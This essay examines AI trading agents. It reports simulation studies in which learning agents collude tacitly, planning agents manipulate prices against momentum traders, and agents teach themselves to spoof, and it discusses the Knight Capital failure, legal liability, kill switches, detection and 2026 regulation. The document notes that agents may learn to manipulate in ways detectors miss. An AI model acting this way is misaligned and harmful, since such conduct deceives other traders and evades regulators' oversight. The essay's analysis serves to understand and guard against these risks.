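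The agents could not communicate, yet they often traded less aggressively and earned more than competing speculators would have. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which traders increase their joint profit by competing less, without any agreement to do so. According to Goldstein, it appeared when there was little random trading or a lot, but not in between.

When there was little random trading, the agents learned a form of punishment. If one of them traded too heavily, the price crossed a threshold and the others responded by trading aggressively, which made the heavy trading unprofitable. This works best in a quiet market, where an unusual price is a good sign that an agent has traded too heavily.

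When there was a lot of random trading, the cause was a flaw in how the agents learned. An agent that placed a large order and was unlucky gave that action a low score and stopped trying it, so it never learned that the action was profitable on average. Lucky results did less lasting damage, because the agent repeated the action and the action's score came back down. The agents therefore became too cautious, which happened to benefit them all. Goldstein calls this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the earlier one "artificial intelligence". Both made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

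Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", pointing out that the paper uses variants of it 322 times while its abstract denies any "agreement, communication, or intent". The objection is convincing when faulty learning causes the behaviour, because those agents are not responding to one another. It is weaker when the agents punish one another, because human cartels also use the threat of retaliation to keep members in line. Other traders are worse off in both cases, whether or not the behaviour counts as collusion.

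In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the same researchers then studied agents that could plan, which means anticipating how current actions shape later events. The simulated market included momentum traders, who buy because a price has been rising. After good news, the planning agents bought together and pushed the price above what the news justified. The momentum traders followed, and the agents sold to them at a profit as the price fell back.

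According to Goldstein, agents that only reacted to past results behaved differently. Agents began to manipulate the price once they could plan, which supports Wellman and Rajan's claim that more competent agents will take initiative at wider levels. Wellman's four levels describe what a single agent does, but this manipulation depends on the other agents in the market, so a firm could test its own agent alone and find nothing wrong.

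### From simulations to real markets

People do spoof real markets. Byrd notes that the US futures regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record settlement of $920 million. Such cases show that manipulation can be profitable in real markets, but not that software has learned to manipulate without being programmed to. The evidence for self-taught manipulation comes from simulations, and Goldstein says that no available data show which traders use which algorithms. A learning agent could already be spoofing a real market without outsiders knowing that it had taught itself to.

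Goldstein argues that simulations are more reliable for algorithms than laboratory experiments are for people, because people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, whereas an algorithm cannot detect that it is in one. This answers one worry about simulations well, but the simulated market may still be unrealistic. In the July 2026 experiment, the same learning method's profit became unreliable when the researchers raised volatility to a realistic level.

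Volatility does not protect markets from every kind of manipulation, however. The 2026 agent's 21 steps represent about two-fifths of a trading day, long enough for unrelated news to move the price, but Coscia held his 17 lots for about a third of a second. Wang and Wellman cite a study of Korea Exchange accounts which found that spoofers usually choose volatile stocks. A fast agent that trades through the order book may therefore succeed where the 2026 agent failed.

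The simulations are also weak in how they model other traders. Byrd's high-frequency traders followed fixed rules and kept losing money to the agent, but a real firm would probably change its program or stop trading, as one did because of Coscia. The price formula in the 2026 paper does not adapt at all. Simulated profits are therefore likely to be too high, particularly over long periods. But the agents in these experiments were fairly simple, and a trading firm could use more capable ones with better data.

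Learning by trial and error in a live market is expensive, so a firm has good reason to train its agent in a simulated one first. If the simulated traders are unrealistically easy to fool, the agent may learn to spoof and then place the same false orders in a real market, even if they no longer make money.

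## Who answers for the agent, and what safeguards could work

Trading software can do great damage without learning anything or deceiving anyone. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital received 212 small customer orders, and over the next 45 minutes its software sent millions of orders into the market to fill them. A piece of old code caused this, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

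Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent those to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 its programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for retail investors, and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

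When the scheme opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the setting started Power Peg. The counter no longer stopped it, so it kept sending child orders for each parent order. Knight ended up with an unwanted long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Closing these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the failure. The often repeated figure of $440 million, which Kumar also gives, was Knight's early estimate.

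Kumar also blames "testing software" and describes the damage as limited to Knight. But the SEC found that the software, Power Peg, was a discontinued function, and that Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent in 75 stocks. Some other traders therefore got worse prices than they should have, and some got better ones.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Its systems sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. While the orders were going out, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and this started Power Peg on those servers too.

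### Poor controls and intent

The Knight case is legally relevant because the SEC did not have to show that anyone at the firm wanted the bad orders. It is not evidence for Wellman and Rajan's prediction about more competent agents, since Knight's software had no profit goal and took no initiative. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. The SEC called Knight's violations "willful", but according to a footnote this means only that the person "knows what he is doing", whether or not he knows that it breaks a rule. Knight paid $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

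Spoofing law has an intent requirement. In the United States, the authorities have to prove that somebody placed an order intending to cancel it before execution. Coscia's program made this fairly easy to prove, because he had designed it to withdraw the large orders as soon as anyone filled part of one.

Suppose instead that a firm trains an agent only to make a profit, and the agent learns to spoof, as Byrd's did in simulation. The developer chose the learning method and the reward but never planned a false order. The operator, who runs the agent daily, wanted profitable trades and may have looked only at each day's results. The firm is a legal person, but courts generally infer a company's intent from that of its people, and nobody there intended to deceive.

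That leaves the agent. In one sense it did plan to cancel the bids, since placing them earned a high score partly because withdrawing them later would be profitable. But a court cannot imprison software or take money from it, and Boddington and colleagues ask what would count as intention in such a system.

A regulator could instead test whether the agent would still place the order if it could not cancel it. Investigators could run a copy of the agent in a simulated market with cancellation disabled. But many honest market makers would also fail this test, because they would post far fewer orders if they could not withdraw them.

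The gap narrows once somebody notices the pattern. If an operator sees it and leaves the agent running, a court could reasonably treat that choice as intent. Broader anti-fraud rules can also cover reckless conduct. But if knowledge creates liability, a firm has a reason not to look closely at how its agent makes money.

### Three ways to repair the law

One proposal is strict liability, which makes a firm responsible for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar, discusses it in another paper in the special issue. According to Boddington and colleagues' summary, he argues that lawmakers could extend strict liability to machines fairly easily in contract law and in tort law, which covers compensation for harm, but that criminal guilt is harder because it depends on ideas about responsibility that do not obviously fit a machine.

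One objection to strict liability is that a careful firm would pay as much as a careless one, which might discourage firms from using learning agents that benefit the market. Strict liability for spoofing would also need a new definition of spoofing. Without its intent requirement, the US definition covers any order that a trader places and then cancels, which includes much of a market maker's ordinary work.

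Lawmakers could judge orders by their effects. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already does this partly, since it covers orders that are likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Under such a rule, it matters much less whether a person or a learning process came up with the tactic. But honest orders can also mislead. A pension fund that places a large order and then changes its mind has given a false signal, and Knight moved dozens of share prices by accident. An effects rule therefore needs exceptions for legitimate reasons, and deciding whether a reason was legitimate raises some of the same questions about intent. The rule also requires proof that the orders caused the effect, which is difficult when thousands of programs react to one another.

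Another approach is to punish the failure to supervise, as the SEC did with Knight. King and colleagues discuss a version from criminal law, in which a developer or user is liable if the offence was a natural and probable consequence of their reckless or negligent conduct. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that heads of trading would be responsible if AI agents went wrong, and stressed the need for rigorous testing.

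US law already imposes much of this duty on brokers. The market access rule also requires controls reasonably designed to ensure compliance with "all regulatory requirements". A broker that let a learning agent trade without checking for spoofing might break this rule even if nobody had the intent that spoofing law requires. But the duty does not apply to a software developer who has no access to an exchange.

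Supervision can also be reduced to paperwork. Knight kept written procedures, held regular reviews and obtained an annual certificate from its chief executive, and its compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in a live market. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems had similar weaknesses. Supervising a learning agent is harder still, because its behaviour can change and tests on a single agent would miss tacit collusion.

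The size of the penalty matters more for manipulation than it did for Knight, whose fine was less than 3 percent of its loss. The loss itself gave Knight a strong reason to avoid a repeat. A firm whose agent spoofs successfully makes money, so only the penalty gives it a financial reason to stop. If the gain is *g*, the chance of punishment is *p* and the total penalty is *F*, spoofing loses money on average only when *pF* is greater than *g*. With a gain of $1 million and a one-in-twenty chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million.

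Supervision is still the most practical of these safeguards. Regulators can examine a firm's tests, limits and records before any harm occurs, without having to decide what a program intended. Supervision works best alongside an effects rule, because firms would then know what to test for.

### Rules, norms and automatic limits

Wellman and Rajan want clearer boundaries, but these help only if developers can turn them into rules an agent can follow. A ban on orders above a certain size is easy to program, but a ban on misleading other traders isn't, because the program would need some measure of what those traders believe.

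Norms could cover part of what the law leaves vague. For example, firms might agree to test every learning agent for manipulative behaviour and share what they find. The handbook chapter *Ethics for Automated Financial Markets* offers criteria for a prudent and ethical trading system, and describes the evolution of lightly regulated systems towards effective markets as largely under way. Knight gives reason for doubt, because it had a strong financial interest in prudence yet did not require a second technician to check new code on the software that sent its orders to market. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the disaster.

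Automatic limits need less agreement about ethics. A program can compare every outgoing order with the customer's original request, or stop trading when a position passes a fixed size. Either control could have prevented most of Knight's loss. In July 2026 the Bank of England was exploring a similar idea for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

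A kill switch has to trigger automatically, because people react too slowly, and it has to stop the right thing. It also leaves the firm holding whatever it owned at that moment, and if many firms' switches trip together, buyers and sellers disappear just when others need to trade. Loss and position limits do little against manipulation, because a spoofing agent can make steady profits with small positions and never come near either limit.

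### Public warning agents and better detection

In his 2016 talk, Wellman suggested building public versions of Arb-Bot that search for opportunities as a trading firm's agent would, but do not trade. They would alert people to what private AI systems might be finding. If a public agent reported a gap between the price of a fund and the price of the shares it holds, other traders could close the gap, and regulators would learn which parts of the market were vulnerable.

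Publicizing an ordinary arbitrage opportunity is the remedy for it, because the opportunity disappears once enough people use it. But an immediate public alert about a weakness that allows manipulation could do harm by informing manipulators before the exchange has changed its rules. The operators would do better to warn the exchange privately first, as security researchers often do with software flaws. A public agent would also have poorer data and slower connections than the best trading firms, so it might find a weakness only after someone had exploited it.

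Wellman also hoped for better detection. His group reproduced spoofing in simulated markets partly to find its "signature", a pattern that surveillance software could look for in real records. Researchers know for certain which simulated traders are spoofing, which they rarely know with real data. But a detector trained on one form of manipulation may be worse at recognising another. Byrd's detector gave a lower average score to the agent that taught itself to spoof than to the program with fixed spoofing rules.

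Detection is harder when offences are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million trading accounts are spoofing, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest accounts. It would flag 90 spoofers and 9,999 honest traders, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct. Investigators would still have to review every alert and determine intent in each case.

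Manipulators also adapt, and Wellman told Kumar that automated manipulation could lead to "something of an arms race" with the systems built to catch it. A learning agent can adapt without anyone planning it. If detection leads to fines and the fines count against its reward, the agent may learn to stop manipulating or to manipulate in ways the detector misses. Regulators can keep their methods secret and update them often, but that makes it harder to explain to an honest firm why its orders looked suspicious.

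Wellman thought in 2016 that agencies such as the SEC were "outgunned" in technology. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, has since turned to AI itself, an effort its chairman, Michael Selig, discussed in October 2026 (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). The agency's staff had shrunk by roughly 25 percent since 2025, according to Inabinet (2026) in *CFTC's Selig Credits AI Efficiency Amid Staffing Crunch*, leaving fewer people to follow up on alerts.

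### Traders that are hard to fool, and slower markets

Detection allows a manipulator to be punished afterwards. Developers could also make manipulation unprofitable by building trading agents that false orders cannot fool. The simplest way is to ignore the order book, which defeated Wang and Wellman's spoofer but gives up useful information. An agent could instead rely more on completed trades, which cost real money to fake, or give less weight to new orders, at the risk of reacting too slowly to real changes in demand. Such defences also place the burden on potential victims, and they do nothing about manipulation that uses genuine trades.

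Wellman's most ambitious proposal, which he first made on his blog in 2009, was to change the market itself. Most exchanges trade continuously, so however fast a trader is, it pays to be slightly faster. In a call market, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, perhaps one second, keeps them hidden, and then matches them all at a single price. Suppose that during one second buyers bid for 300 shares at $30.02, 200 at $30.00 and 400 at $29.98, while sellers offer 200 at $29.98, 300 at $30.00 and 400 at $30.02. The exchange looks for the price at which the most shares can trade:

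| Price | Shares wanted at this price or higher | Shares offered at this price or lower | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29.98 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| $30.00 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| $30.02 | 300 | 900 | 300 |

All 500 shares trade at $30.00, regardless of which orders arrived first. With one auction a second, a head start of 200 microseconds helps only if news arrives in the last 200 microseconds before an auction, which is one five-thousandth of the time. Because orders are hidden, a spoofer's false bids cannot influence other traders. A false order still waiting when the auction runs can also execute, so placing one is risky.

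The protection is weaker if the exchange publishes unfilled orders after each auction, because a spoofer can then try to influence the next one. An agent could still push a benchmark up with real purchases or collude tacitly with others. Investors also lose the ability to trade instantly, though a one-second delay matters little to most people.

Competition between exchanges may be the biggest obstacle to auctions. If one exchange adopts them and others keep trading continuously, fast firms can trade there instead, and the auction exchange may lose business. Regulators could require every exchange to switch, but they would be redesigning the whole market for benefits that Wellman himself called "potential".

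### Regulators and traders in 2026

US regulators were still asking basic questions about autonomous agents in late 2026. In May, CFTC chair Selig had indicated that the agency might write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice, according to *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. In September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables on new financial technology. The first, on 28 October, included a panel on whether and how the agency's existing framework applies when autonomous agents trade for market participants. The agenda proposed no new rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). That day Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for suggestions, Law360 reported in *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

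On 27 May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that trade shares for them. It classes the agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). On 23 June seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions and asked for answers by 31 July. They worried that Robinhood's description could let brokers avoid the usual investor protections, and they asked whether AI developers could be held accountable. They also warned that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades.

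This arrangement divides responsibility even more than a trading firm does. One company builds the AI model, a customer gives it a goal, and a broker carries out the orders. If the agent learned or improvised a manipulative tactic, each could blame the others. The market access rule partly addresses this by requiring a broker that gives customers access to an exchange to control the risks of their orders, whether a person or a program chose them.

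British officials' public warnings became more pointed over about a year. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By June 2026, Breeden was saying that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (quoted in FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). In November 2026, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

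The Financial Policy Committee examined similar risks in its assessment that month, including what happens when many agents respond to the same information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These warnings are about what could happen, so they do not contradict Hall's 2025 statement, but they suggest that officials no longer regard the problem as remote.

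St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that many professional traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep people in work for a while. Traders have an interest in believing this, but the argument about relationships is plausible for large or unusual trades, where a buyer may need to find a seller by phone and trust them not to spread the news. It is much less plausible for small trades in well-known shares, for which several US brokers already offer agents.
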